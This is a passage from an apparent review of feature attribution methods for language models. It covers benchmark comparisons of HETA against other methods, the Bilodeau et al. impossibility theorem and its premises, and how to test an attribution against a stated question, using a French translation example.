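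Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 14B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using biographies, questions about stories, and word pairs separated by distracting sentences. One of their measures, Soft-NC, is how much the predictions shift when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. On the word pairs, HETA scored 10.3 for GPT-J. The next best method scored 2.05, Integrated Gradients 1.87 and rollout 0.41. For Llama, HETA scored 9.9 and the next best method 1.55. These gaps are large, but HETA includes a masking measurement, so a perturbation test is likely to favour it. The comparison also left out ALTI-Logit and every form of LRP.

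A further test used 2,000 texts that join part of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. The score is the share of attribution on important tokens in the science passage minus the share on those in the story. Since all the shares add up to 1, the score can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. These values can't follow the stated definition, so the ranking is hard to rely on. The paper also calls the labels human annotations in places, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced them.

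None of these three comparisons of decoder-only attributions included translation, so there is much less direct evidence on how well the methods explain LLM translation than one might expect from the number of benchmarks.

### What an impossibility result rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a mathematical reason for doubting some methods. Their result has three premises:

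- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline.
- **Linearity.** If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- **A rich class of models.** The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that behave very differently close to the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

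Under these premises, the scores can be no better than guessing for some questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output.

Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 0.6 at the actual input $x = 1$. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 0.6. A model whose output is still rising at $x = 1$ gets the same score as one whose output peaked at 0.8 and is now falling, so we can't tell from the score whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output.

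The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but it doesn't apply directly to the main methods for translation because they don't meet its premises. ALTI+ scores add up to one whatever the output is, ALTI-Logit leaves part of the logit with the feed-forward blocks, and AttnLRP loses relevance at the softmax. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make these methods reliable. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity can't guarantee success, not that Integrated Gradients fails on any particular translation model.

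### Testing against a stated question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, because running the model on changed inputs can then often answer it. Nguyen's rule for doing this with generative models is to change only the tokens that were eligible for attribution, hold fixed whatever the attribution held fixed, and measure the same score.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir.", and the question is which prompt word accounts for "noir" given the prefix "Le chien est". The test should remove "black" from the prompt, keep the French prefix, and measure the change in the log-probability of "noir". Removing "chien" from the prefix would instead test how much "noir" depends on that French word. If the attribution concerns the whole translation, the test should rescore "Le chien est noir." with the changed prompt rather than let the model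 write a new translation.

Stating the question that an attribution method answers helps to interpret the comparisons. Jantsch and colleagues measured the probability of a particular answer, whereas rollout and Information Flow Routes explain only a hidden vector. The poor results of these two methods show that they are bad at finding the evidence for a chosen word. To test how well they explain the hidden vector, one would remove the top-ranked tokens and measure how far the vector moves. Stating the question doesn't remove the problem of strange inputs, because the model still has to continue "Le chien est" from a sentence with a missing word.
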